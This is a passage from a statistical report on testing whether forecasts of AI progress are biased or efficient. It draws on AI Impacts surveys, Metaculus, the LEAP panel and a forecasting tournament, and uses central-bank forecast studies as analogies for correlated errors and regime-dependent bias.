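The stated forecasts still score best, but by a much smaller margin. The number of tasks achieved is more informative. If the tasks are independent, the ten achieved are 0.4 standard deviations from the 9.2 that the stated forecasts predict. They are at least two standard deviations from the 4.9 expected if the forecasts were 1.5 times later and the 15.1 expected if they were 1.5 times earlier. But Levermore was unsure how many tasks labs had achieved and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15. If the true number was 15, the experts were too pessimistic by a factor of about 1.5. If it was 7, the stated forecasts and the later ones fit about equally well.

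The experts were much better at predicting how many tasks AI would achieve than which ones. Someone who gave all 32 tasks the same 29% chance would also have scored 0.22. The experts' probabilities were somewhat informative, averaging 37% for the tasks that Levermore judged achieved and 25% for the others. But the Mincer–Zarnowitz slope is only about 0.5 (standard error 0.36), which suggests that the experts exaggerated the differences between tasks. Levermore judged the forecasts more favourably because randomly reassigning them among the tasks gave a score of 0.31, but that was a single random draw. The average over all possible draws is 0.27.

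Whether the experts look biased also depends on the wording of the question. Some respondents instead estimated the probability that a task would be feasible within 10, 20 or 50 years. For composing a song that reaches the US top forty, the median respondent gave a 50% chance within ten years under one wording and a 27.5% chance under the other. Levermore compared the wordings on ten tasks and found that asking for probabilities gave later forecasts on five, earlier ones on two and the same on three. Experts who look unbiased on the answers Levermore scored might therefore look somewhat pessimistic on the others. The ten-year period ended in 2026, so an analyst can now check this.

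### Early and late arrivals

Scott Alexander graded the same 32 forecasts in *Through a Glass Darkly*, written for the magazine *Asterisk*. He found that experts predicted six milestones too early and six too late, "showing no consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism". His table lists 11 milestones as achieved by 2023, on average 2.1 years before the median forecast. It also lists six that were due by 2023 and had not happened, plus three that had arrived up to a year late, so the number of late milestones could equally be nine.

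Counting early and late arrivals only partly solves the problem of missing milestones. All six early arrivals had a median forecast of 2026, and in 2023 it was too soon for any milestone with that forecast to be late. A fair count would include only the 11 milestones forecast for 2023 or earlier, of which two arrived on time, nine were late and none was early. Of the 15 milestones forecast for 2026, six had already arrived, while the experts' probabilities implied about four. The experts seem to have been too optimistic about the tasks they considered easiest and perhaps too pessimistic about the next group, which fits the slope of 0.5.

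A survival model uses all 32 milestones at once. Write *m* for the forecast median wait in years, and *t* for the years from 2016 until the milestone happened or, if it had not, until 2023. One simple model sets the probability that a milestone is still missing after *t* years at

exp(−H), where H = ln 2 · (t/m)².

For a median of ten years, this distribution puts the 10% point at about four years and the 90% point at 18. The survey's typical answers were 5 years for the first and 15 or 20 for the second, so the shape is roughly right. If the forecasts are unbiased, the values of H should add up, on average, to the number of milestones achieved. They add up to 18.2, but only 11 were achieved. Multiplying every forecast wait by *k* divides the total by *k*², so the best estimate is *k* = √(18.2/11) ≈ 1.3. Progress was slower than forecast on this measure, even though the achieved milestones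 came 2.1 years early on average. The 95% confidence interval for *k* runs from about 1.0 to 1.7, so this result is also consistent with unbiased forecasts.

AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022. The earliest median forecast in that survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than forecast and none came late or on time. Better evidence than this count is that the experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. ChatGPT appeared about three months after the survey closed, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five new milestones that the experts had placed four to ten years away.

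Some respondents were also badly informed about what AI had already done. In 2019 a program called Pluribus beat leading poker players, which met one of the milestones, yet the median forecast for that milestone in 2022 was 2027. Two other milestones were met in 2021, but the median forecast for both was 2025. If respondents accepted that those achievements met the definitions, their forecasts were inefficient whatever happened later. A few answered zero years, but others may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something already done.

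The favourable result for the 2016 survey also depends on ChatGPT, which is credited with five of the 11 milestones on Alexander's list. An analyst who scored the 2016 forecasts in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, would have found at most six milestones achieved, against roughly nine expected, and might have concluded that experts were too optimistic.

### Disputes over what was achieved

Neither repair works unless people can agree on which milestones have happened. Several of the 2016 definitions left room for argument.

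- **StarCraft.** DeepMind's program AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players but did not reliably beat the champions. Levermore first counted this as beating "the best" players and then changed the verdict.
- **The history essay.** The task was to write a high-school essay that would get high grades. Alexander counted it as achieved in 2023, exactly the year that the experts had forecast. Levermore did not, partly because a history teacher gave a ChatGPT essay 5 out of 9. Counting it would raise the experts' Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.
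- **Sorting code.** The system was supposed to write a sorting algorithm in Python when given only a description of a sorted list and some examples. Language models had seen such algorithms in their training data, and people disagreed about whether this broke the rule.
- **Transcription.** Levermore accepted that AI could transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person, while others doubted it. Alexander's table for the 2016 survey lists the task as achieved in 2022, but the table for the 2022 survey lists it as not achieved.

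The most awkward case is the video game Angry Birds. The experts were 90% sure that AI would be able to beat the best human players by 2022, but no AI had. However, they were forecasting what labs could do if they chose to, and apparently no leading lab had made a serious attempt, so the milestone may have been feasible. In the survival model, this game accounts for 2.1 of the 18.2 expected achievements.

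### Tests that need no outcome

It may be decades before anyone can check forecasts of machines that outperform people at every task, but an analyst can still test whether the forecasters revise their answers sensibly. In *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987), William Nordhaus based such a test on the fact that an efficient forecaster's revisions are unpredictable.

Let f₁ be the mean forecast of an outcome *y* given the information I₁, and let f₂ be the forecast after the forecaster has learned more, given I₂. Then

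E[f₂ | I₁] = E[ E[y | I₂] | I₁ ] = E[y | I₁] = f₁,

so E[f₂ − f₁ | I₁] = 0.

Forecasters who expect that in a year they will predict an earlier date should move their forecast earlier now. The usual test is to regress each revision on the one before it. A positive slope suggests that forecasters take in news too slowly, since one revision tends to be followed by another in the same direction, while a negative slope suggests that they overreact and then move back.

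Milestones that have not happened yet complicate this test too. Suppose a milestone has a 10% chance of happening each year, so the average wait is always ten years. If it does not happen this year, the forecast date moves one year later. If it does happen, the date moves nine years earlier. The average revision is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so the forecaster is efficient. But among milestones that have not happened, the forecast date moves one year later every year.

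An old joke in the field, known as Platt's law, is that forecasters always say advanced AI is 30 years away. The example shows that such forecasts can be efficient as long as the milestone has not arrived. Alexander found that between 2016 and 2022 the median forecast date for the 32 tasks slipped by three years, half the time that had passed. The dates moved later for 27 tasks and earlier for five. Some slippage is normal for tasks that are still unachieved, so these figures alone do not show that respondents were repeating a comfortable number of years.

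*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin, 2021) tests the size of revisions. If *p* is the probability someone gives an event, the uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. The movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. For an efficient forecaster, average movement equals the average fall in uncertainty. For one revision from p₁ to p₂, this is true because the average of p₂ is p₁, so both quantities equal E[p₂²] − p₁².

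A forecaster who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 50% and up to 80% again has a movement of 3 × 0.3² = 0.27, but their uncertainty has fallen by only 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. If a forecaster's movement is three times the fall in uncertainty across many questions, the forecaster is reacting to noise. On one question, the same ratio may be bad luck, because news is sometimes misleading and a good forecaster has to respond to it.

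The same rule applies to dates if the forecaster reports a mean. The squared revisions to that mean, in years, should on average equal the fall in the variance of the forecaster's distribution.

### Dates from AI Impacts' surveys

AI Impacts has asked four times by what date there is a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task. It has also asked when all occupations could be automated. The dates below come from Portfolio, Alexander, and Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*.

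| Survey | Every task | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

All three revisions in the first column moved the date earlier. If earlier and later revisions were equally likely, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time. Regressing each revision on the previous one would use only two data points. The second column doesn't even show a consistent direction, because between 2016 and 2022 the date for occupations moved 26 years later while the date for tasks moved slightly earlier.

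The revisions are also small relative to the uncertainty. If 2059 is used as the 2022 date, the forecast for the "every task" milestone changed by −2, −12 and −5 years. The squares of these changes add up to 173. An efficient forecaster who started with a standard deviation of about 13 years and ended with complete certainty would produce the same total on average. The starting uncertainty was probably much larger than that, since the 2023 respondents put 20 years between the 10% date and the 50% date. The movement test therefore gives no sign of overreaction.

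A more basic difficulty is that Nordhaus's derivation follows one forecaster who learns more over time, while AI Impacts mostly surveyed different people each time. Only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records that the questions hardly changed. However, the 2016 and 2022 surveys invited authors from two conferences, and the later ones invited authors from six conferences and journals. The largest revision in the first column, from 2022 to 2023, coincides with both that change and the release of ChatGPT.

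A change of respondents can move a median a long way even if nobody changes their mind. If 45% of a sample expects a milestone in 2040 and the rest expect it in 2070, the median is 2070. If the first group grows to 55%, the median becomes 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this kind of selection among the weaknesses of expert surveys, since researchers who are optimistic about the field may be overrepresented. Zhang and colleagues compared their 296 respondents with a similar population surveyed in 2016, but even with similar recruitment, any difference could still reflect who answered.

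### Metaculus dates

On Metaculus, a forecasting website, users can revise their predictions at any time, and the site combines them into one forecast that gives more weight to people with good records. Alexander followed a question about when an AI system would be able to pass a university entrance exam, interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games and pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a human. The forecast began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI released its language model GPT-3. It then rose by about 15 years before dropping sharply around April 2022, when Google published results for a larger model, PaLM. By the time Alexander wrote, the forecast was about 25 years earlier than at the start.

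Alexander thought that users had overreacted to GPT-3 and then added 15 years back "for approximately no reason". The reversals look like overreaction, but the movement test is less clear. The squares of the revisions, about −22, +15 and −18 years, add up to 1,033, so an efficient forecaster would have needed an initial standard deviation of at least 32 years. That is a lot, but the forecast date was itself about 35 years away, and if a milestone has a constant chance of happening each year, the standard deviation of the wait is as large as the average wait.

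There are also reasons to distrust the calculation. It includes only the three revisions, and adding smaller movements would raise the total. The site reports a median, and the rule about squared revisions does not hold exactly for medians. The users who forecast on a question and the weights they receive also change over time, so some of the movement may come from those changes rather than from news or overreaction. Metaculus's forecast on a separate question, about the first "general" AI system, was 2031 around the end of 2024, according to 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?*. The two series have tended to move together, so they should not be treated as independent evidence.

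### The same people nine months apart

Data from LEAP, the monthly expert panel, can show how the same person's forecasts change over time. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, its members estimated how important AI would be by 2040. They assigned probabilities to the levels of a scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The Forecasting Research Institute compared the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who responded both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

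These data suit Nordhaus's test better than the AI Impacts dates do. The same people answer each time, the question has a fixed date, and the analyst computes the mean from each person's stated probabilities. The only remaining source of selection bias is that people who left the panel may have changed their minds differently from those who stayed.

About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Among 264 people, that would be about 40 large increases and 29 large decreases. Even if everyone had revised independently, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The rise in the averages could still be statistically significant, but that would not show the forecasts were inefficient. All 264 people lived through the same nine months, and if AI news in that period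 was better than expected, efficient forecasters should mostly have revised upwards.

Several upward revisions in a row would not settle whether a forecaster is biased. Suppose an efficient forecaster gives a 20% chance to very rapid progress. The probability that this forecast ever reaches 80% can be as high as 25%, because forecasts that reach 80% must turn out right 80% of the time, and 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20. The forecast may get there through an unbroken series of small increases, which in hindsight may make the forecaster look too slow to accept the evidence.

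To reject efficiency, an analyst would have to show that earlier revisions predicted later ones, using revisions by the same people over many separate periods. LEAP's repeated question has so far produced only one revision per person. The analyst can still take a first look at movement by comparing each person's squared change in the mean with the fall in the variance of that person's probabilities. But all 264 comparisons would depend on the same nine months of news.

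## Forecast errors with a common cause

One new model can unexpectedly raise scores on many benchmarks at once, so forecasts of different benchmarks can be wrong for the same reason, just as the forecasts of LEAP's members were. Economists call such a development a common shock.

One common cause of forecast errors was OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had commissioned forecasts of the June 2023 records on MATH, a set of mathematics competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that GPT-4 set the record on MMLU and that a version with extra training in mathematics set the one on MATH. Anyone who underestimated GPT-4 was therefore likely to underestimate both scores. The two errors can still differ, as they did for Steinhardt, whose own median forecasts were slightly too high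 for MATH and too low for MMLU.

### Counting the independent cases

Suppose the error on benchmark *i* is

eᵢ = c + uᵢ,

where *c* is a surprise that affects every benchmark equally and *uᵢ* is specific to one benchmark. Let ρ be the share of the errors' variance that comes from *c*. It is also the correlation between any two errors. If each error has variance σ², the average of *n* errors has variance

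σ²·[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

With independent errors it would be σ²/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent errors whose average would be equally precise:

effective n = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For 20 benchmarks and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more benchmarks hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

| Correlation ρ | 4 benchmarks | 20 benchmarks | 100 benchmarks |
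|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The ordinary t-test is even more misleading than these numbers indicate, because it estimates the standard error from the spread among the forecast errors, which a common surprise doesn't change. If a breakthrough adds ten points to all 20 scores, for example, every error rises by ten but the spread stays the same. With 20 benchmarks and ρ = 0.5, a test meant to reject 5% of unbiased forecasters would reject about 65% of them.

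The average error on AI Digest's four benchmarks was +6.6 points, with a standard error of 6.0 if the errors are independent. If the correlation between errors (ρ) is 0.5, the standard error rises to 13.5, and the average is only half a standard error from zero. We can't estimate ρ from these four errors because they all come from the same year.

A common shock can also make efficient forecasters fail a test of efficiency. If a training method adds 20 points to every mathematics benchmark one year and nothing to the rest, a benchmark's subject will predict that year's forecast error. Forecasters knew the subjects, but they could not have known which one would benefit, and the next year it might be programming. *Unanticipated Aggregate Disturbances and Tests of the Life-Cycle Consumption Model* raises the same objection to studies of American families' income. Efficient forecasters' errors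 should be unrelated to earlier information over many years, but an economy-wide surprise can make the two related across families in any one year. The paper presents evidence of this in a long-running household survey.

### More forecasters, the same outcomes

If AI Digest had recruited ten times as many respondents, the Cybench score would still have been 82% at the end of 2025. A larger survey would estimate the group's belief more precisely, but it would provide no further evidence about whether that belief was too low on average.

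The formula for effective sample size applies to forecasters as well as benchmarks. Suppose 100 people forecast one score. Their forecasts typically differ from the group's average by about 5 points, and that average typically differs from the score by 10. The error they share then accounts for 10²/(10² + 5²), or 80%, of the variance of their errors, so the 100 errors provide about as much information as 1.25 independent ones.

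Discussion among forecasters can further raise the correlation between their errors, since it spreads mistakes as well as facts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament first forecast alone, then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or domain experts. They typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

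Some of the questions about AI also had fewer respondents than the headline total of 169 participants. One question was whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%, but the experts' figure is the median of only five people's forecasts, as Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute reported.

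### The tournament's results

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, and by mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of its questions. The institute counts 172 questions, while *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* counts 59. The institute probably counts different dates for the same quantity as separate questions. If so, the 38 results cover fewer than 38 subjects and are more closely related than the count suggests.

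Across all 38, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about rare events that didn't occur and quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule.

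The institute also found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions and their beliefs about long-term risks from AI, so short-term accuracy is little help in deciding whose long-term forecasts to trust.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. These are the probabilities they gave to the actual results on MATH, MMLU, QuALITY (a test of understanding long texts) and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

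| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold medal | 8.6% | 2.3% |

In its summary, the institute calls these the probabilities of the "achieved outcomes" and does not define the outcomes further. They are most naturally read as the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one for a benchmark, and the chance of a gold medal by July 2025 for the olympiad. The benchmark deadline is also unclear, because Steinhardt gives it as 2024 and the institute gives it as June 2025 in its posts on X.

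The definition matters most for MATH. According to Steinhardt, the domain experts' 95th percentile for 2024 was a score of 95%. Barnett's Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) resolved at 94.8% for the best score by 1 January 2025. On those figures, the experts gave a score that high roughly a 5% chance, not 21.4%. The difference may be because the tournament used an earlier deadline, stricter rules or another way of combining the experts' answers.

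### From four probabilities to one test

If the four results were independent, the probability of all four would be the product of the separate figures:

- domain experts: 0.214 × 0.25 × 0.435 × 0.086 ≈ 0.2%
- superforecasters: 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.003%

At the other extreme, one development could bring about all four results. The joint probability can't be higher than that of the least likely result, so it is at most 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters. These limits are 43 times the experts' figure under independence and about 740 times the superforecasters'.

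None of these numbers is a p-value. If four outcomes landed exactly on a forecaster's medians, the forecaster would have shown no bias, but each outcome would have had a 50% chance of being at least that high, and the product would be 6%. With 20 benchmarks, the product would be about one in a million.

A proper test can use the normal distribution to convert each probability into a surprise, measured in standard deviations. The experts' figure for MATH becomes a surprise of 0.79, because a normally distributed outcome lands at least 0.79 standard deviations above its mean 21.4% of the time. The four surprises add up to 3.0 for the experts and 5.6 for the superforecasters. If the forecasts were right, this total would have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of √(4 × (1 + 3ρ)). The table gives the chance of a total at least as high as each group's.

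| Correlation ρ | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.7% | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 23% | 8.0% |

At the 5% level, the experts' forecasts pass whatever the correlation, but the superforecasters' pass only if ρ is above about 0.64. Even these results may overstate the case for bias, because the olympiad question could be scored by 2025 only if AI won a gold medal. Without that question, and with ρ at 0.5, the figures are 25% for the experts and 7% for the superforecasters. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, which could shift the result in either direction.

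In a comment on Steinhardt's post, a tournament participant wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result "many months before the public". Even when a few insiders already know a result, the other forecasters may have no way to foresee it.

Some news was public, though. In July 2022 Google's Minerva model raised the MATH record from 7% to 50%. The superforecasters' initial forecasts, from around that month, had a 95th percentile of only 55% for 2024. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to predict Minerva, while the experts may have heard of it in time. Both groups could revise their forecasts until October, so the final forecasts are a fairer test of efficiency.

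### Were the forecasters pessimistic about all technology?

For comparison, both superforecasters and domain experts overestimated progress on two of the tournament's climate questions. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The median forecasts were 0.32 million tonnes from superforecasters and 0.60 million from domain experts, which are 32 and 60 times the actual amount. Both groups also expected green hydrogen to be cheaper than it turned out to be.

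These errors count against the idea that superforecasters underestimate technological progress in general, because they did not underestimate carbon capture. The comparison is weaker for the experts, because the institute judges them on questions in their own field, so the AI experts and the climate experts are largely different people.

The climate results do not show whether the AI errors came from a bias specific to AI or from a few years of unexpectedly fast progress. An unbiased forecaster could have been unlucky in both subjects, underestimating progress in AI and overestimating it in climate technology. The climate errors may also have a common cause. Hydrogen production and carbon capture both need a lot of energy and investment, so high energy prices or interest rates could have held them back.

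*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found that forecasts of AI progress had been too low for benchmarks and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. It covered 69 questions that had clear answers by June 2023, out of 111 that Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned from Metaculus in 2019. Taken together, the forecasts showed no evidence of bias, but the differences between benchmarks and the other categories were statistically significant.

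Some of those other questions had little to do with AI capabilities, such as a set about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Prieto's significance tests also assumed that the questions within a category were independent. That assumption may not hold for benchmarks, although Prieto saw no obvious common cause behind the biggest errors.

### Standard errors that allow for shared surprises

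Economists had the same problem with surveys in which dozens of professionals forecast the same inflation rate. In *Testing the Rationality of Price Forecasts*, Keane and Runkle (1990) used the individual forecasts but calculated standard errors that allow for correlation between different people's errors. Unlike most earlier studies, theirs did not reject rationality, which this report calls efficiency.

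The calculation for a test of the mean error goes roughly as follows.

1. Put every person's error for every date into one dataset and compute the average.
2. Estimate the variance of a single error, and the covariance between two people's errors for the same date.
3. Include that covariance in the variance of the average. If forecast periods overlap, include the covariance between neighbouring dates too.

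Suppose 100 people forecast a score in each of ten years. Each error has a standard deviation of 10 points, and errors for the same year have a correlation of 0.8. Treating all 1,000 errors as independent gives a standard error of 0.3 points for the mean error. Accounting for the correlation raises it to 2.8 points, about what the analyst would get from the ten yearly group averages alone.

Keane and Runkle nevertheless had a reason to keep the individual forecasts, because the average of efficient forecasts can itself be inefficient. Suppose a score will be 60, plus or minus 10 depending on a new algorithm and plus or minus another 10 depending on new chips. One forecaster learns about the algorithm and the other about the chips. If both hear good news, both say 70 and the score is 80. If one hears good news and the other bad, they say 70 and 50 and the score is 60. Each forecaster is efficient,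 because a forecast of 70 is followed equally often by 80 and 60. But the average forecast is only half as far from 60 as the score is, so a Mincer–Zarnowitz regression on the averages has a slope of 2. An analyst who sees only the published median of an AI survey could mistake such a slope for a fault in the respondents.

They also credited two other choices. They studied forecasters who had financial reasons to be accurate, as forecasters in the tournament and LEAP do. They also compared forecasts with the first published figures, not later revisions. For AI Digest's OSWorld question, that would mean using the score from before Epoch AI's revision, which would be wrong if the first figure had missed a record that already existed at the deadline.

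*Re-examining the rational expectations hypothesis using panel data on multi-period forecasts* (2009) stresses that individual forecasts also let an analyst separate the common surprise from differences between people. Subtracting one person's error from another's cancels out the outcome. The superforecasters gave all four AI results lower probabilities than the experts did, and no common shock can explain that gap. But the gap alone doesn't show which group was biased, and a bias that everyone shares cancels out along with the surprise.

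### Clustering by forecast date

Clustering is a more general version of the same correction. The analyst puts all errors from one forecast date into a cluster, allows any correlation within it, and assumes that different clusters are independent. If every date has the same number of questions, this amounts to averaging the errors for each date and testing whether those averages differ from zero. Ten annual surveys that each cover twenty benchmarks then count as ten observations rather than 200.

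The method is unreliable when there are few dates. With only one, the clustered standard error is zero, because the formula adds up the deviations from the overall average within each cluster, and in a single cluster these cancel out. Applying it to AI Digest's four benchmarks would give an infinite t-statistic for an average error that was not significant in the ordinary test.

With two survey dates, the standard error depends entirely on the gap between two averages, which may be small by chance. Comparing the t-statistic with 1.96, the usual threshold for large samples, would wrongly find bias in 30% of unbiased forecasters. The rate would be 12% with five dates and about 8% with ten. A t-distribution with one fewer degree of freedom than there are dates corrects this if the averages are roughly normal and equally variable, but it raises the threshold for two dates to 12.7. If forecasters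 underestimated progress by an average of 6 points in one survey and 8 in the next, the t-statistic would be 7 and the p-value 9%. A test therefore needs several survey dates, even if each survey covers many benchmarks.

Clusters must also be far enough apart in time to be independent. Consecutive annual surveys with two-year horizons overlap by a year, so the same events can affect the errors in both, and a lasting change in the rate of AI progress could affect every later survey. Tournament participants made all their forecasts during a five-month period in 2022, so clustering by forecast date would leave a single cluster. With such data, the analyst has to assume a value for the correlation between errors and report how the conclusion changes with that value.

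## Tests that let bias differ between periods

Suppose a survey of AI benchmarks runs for eight years. In four of those years, companies have recently adopted a new training method, and the average forecast errors are +8, +12, +9 and +11 points. In the other four years, they are −8, −12, −9 and −11. The eight errors average zero, so the mean-error test gives a t-statistic of 0 and shows no sign of bias. Testing the two groups separately gives average errors of +10 and −10 points, with t-statistics of about +11 and −11.

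Clustering by date corrects the standard error but leaves the average at zero. The analyst therefore has to let the bias differ between regimes, which are periods or states with one stable pattern.

### Separate coefficients for each regime

Let *d* equal 1 for forecasts made in regime A and 0 for forecasts made in regime B. The mean-error test becomes

e = a·d + b·(1 − d) + v,

where *v* is the error term. Least squares sets *a* to the average error in regime A and *b* to the average error in regime B. An analyst can then test whether there is no bias in any regime (a = 0 and b = 0) or whether the bias is equal across regimes (a = b). These are different hypotheses, as some invented cases show.

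| True mean error in A | True mean error in B | No bias in any regime | Equal bias across regimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | True | True |
| +10 | +10 | False | True |
| +10 | −10 | False | False |
| +10 | 0 | False | False |

A user can correct a bias of +10 in both regimes by adding ten points to every forecast, without knowing which regime each one came from. If the bias is +10 in one regime and −10 in the other, adding ten points to every forecast makes half the forecasts worse.

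The usual test of no bias in any regime uses a Wald statistic, which measures how far several estimates are from their hypothesised values, relative to their standard errors. If the two averages are independent and have standard errors s₁ and s₂, it is

W = (a/s₁)² + (b/s₂)².

In large samples, chance alone produces a W above 5.99 only 5% of the time. The statistic for testing whether the bias is equal in both periods is (a − b)²/(s₁² + s₂²), and its 5% threshold is 3.84.

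The test of equal bias is needed even when the average error is significant in only one regime. Suppose the average error is +6 points in regime A and +4 in regime B, each with a standard error of 2.5. The t-statistics are 2.4 and 1.6, so only the bias in A is significant. But the difference between the regimes is 2 points with a standard error of 3.5, which is no evidence that the bias differs.

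Detecting a difference in bias between regimes also takes more data than detecting a single bias. With errors as scattered as AI Digest's, detecting a 6.6-point difference between two regimes takes over 50 errors in each, while detecting a single bias of that size takes almost 30 in total.

The Mincer–Zarnowitz regression can have separate coefficients too:

y = d·(α₁ + β₁f) + (1 − d)·(α₂ + β₂f) + u.

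If the forecasts need no correction in either regime, α₁ = α₂ = 0 and β₁ = β₂ = 1. The weaker hypothesis, that the same line fits both regimes, requires only α₁ = α₂ and β₁ = β₂. Fitting two lines takes a lot of data. If an analyst split AI Digest's four benchmarks into two pairs, each line would pass exactly through its two points, and neither hypothesis could be tested. A version that needs less data keeps one slope for all periods and lets only the intercept change.

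### The Federal Reserve's forecasts in recessions

In *Can the Fed Predict the State of the Economy?*, Sinclair, Joutz and Stekler (2009) used that less demanding version to study the Greenbook, a set of forecasts that US Federal Reserve staff prepare for the bank's policymakers. The bank releases these forecasts about five years later. Earlier research had found that they were unbiased on average, but overestimated economic growth during slowdowns and underestimated it during booms.

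The data run from the end of 1965 to the end of 2003. For each quarter, the authors took the staff's last forecast for that quarter and last forecast for the next one, and compared both with the official estimate published about 45 days after the quarter ended. They then fitted

y = β₀ + β₁f + β₂D + ε,

where *D* is 1 in a recession and 0 otherwise. The recession dates came from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private organisation whose dates most American economists use. These are the results for growth in national output, in percentage points at an annual rate, with standard errors in brackets.

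| Forecast for | Intercept β₀ | Slope β₁ | Recession effect β₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current quarter | 0.32 (0.18) | 0.99 (0.04) | −0.44 (0.34) |
| The next quarter | 1.92 (0.59) | 0.55 (0.16) | −3.74 (0.58) |

The recession effect is small and not significant for the current quarter but very large for the next quarter. When the staff forecast growth of 2%, the fitted line gives actual growth of 3.0% outside recessions and −0.7% in them, so the errors are +1.0 and −2.7 percentage points. Errors of such different sizes can cancel out over the whole period because recessions are much rarer than expansions.

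Forecasts of the other variables show the same pattern one quarter ahead. Unemployment in recessions was about 0.2 points higher than the regression would otherwise predict. The test for inflation used periods of rising and falling inflation instead of recessions, and it showed that the staff underestimated inflation while it was rising.

The staff might have forecast too high or too low on purpose, so Sinclair and colleagues repeated the analysis with a loss function that could penalise overestimates and underestimates differently. They still rejected efficiency for all three variables in the one-quarter-ahead forecasts, but for none of them in the current-quarter forecasts.

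They also compared the staff's forecast made one quarter ahead with the last one made during the quarter itself. In recession quarters, the staff cut expected growth by an average of 1.6 points, which was the right direction, once it could see the recession. In other quarters, it raised expected growth slightly.

### The Bank of Korea and its inflation target

A central bank's inflation forecasts may be biased towards its inflation target. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, tested this with half-yearly data from 1999 to 2024. The bank's target, or the midpoint of its target range, was 3% for most years up to 2015 and has been 2% since.

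They first ran the ordinary tests on all periods together. The average error was not significantly different from zero at the 5% level for any horizon from zero to four quarters. The joint Mincer–Zarnowitz test rejected the forecasts only at four quarters. They then set *d* to 1 if inflation was at or below the target when the bank made the forecast, and to 0 if it was above. They estimated a separate average error for each state.

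| Quarters ahead | Average error, all periods (percentage points) | p-value, all periods | p-value, no bias in either state | Half-years at or below / above target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 26 / 19 |
| 1 | −0.20 | 0.10 | below 0.01 | 23 / 13 |
| 2 | −0.23 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 24 / 18 |
| 3 | −0.30 | 0.52 | below 0.01 | 15 / 10 |
| 4 | +0.13 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 15 / 11 |

The bank's forecasts for one quarter and three quarters ahead were too close to the inflation target, overestimating inflation when it was below the target and underestimating it when it was above. When inflation was above the target, the fitted line for three quarters ahead was y = 4.61 − 0.27f, so higher forecasts were not followed by higher inflation, although this result is based on only ten half-years. Seong and Lee cite a study by Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita that found the same bias toward the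 target in the European Central Bank's forecasts. AI forecasters would show a similar pattern if they always expected progress to return to its usual rate.

The p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. For forecasts three quarters ahead, the separate t-statistics are −2.03 and +1.89. Their squares add up to 7.7, but the reported Wald statistic is 24.9. The difference comes from the estimated correlation between the two averages, and 25 half-years is a small sample for estimating a correlation. The errors also kept the same sign for years at a time, mostly negative in 2013–16 and 2019–20 and positive in 2021–22, so the sample contains far fewer separate episodes than half-years.

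It is also odd that bias appears in forecasts one quarter and three quarters ahead but not clearly in those two or four quarters ahead, possibly because the horizons cover different years. The bank now publishes two sets of forecasts in each half-year, and the forecasts for one and three quarters ahead come from the earlier set. Before 2012 it often published only the later set.

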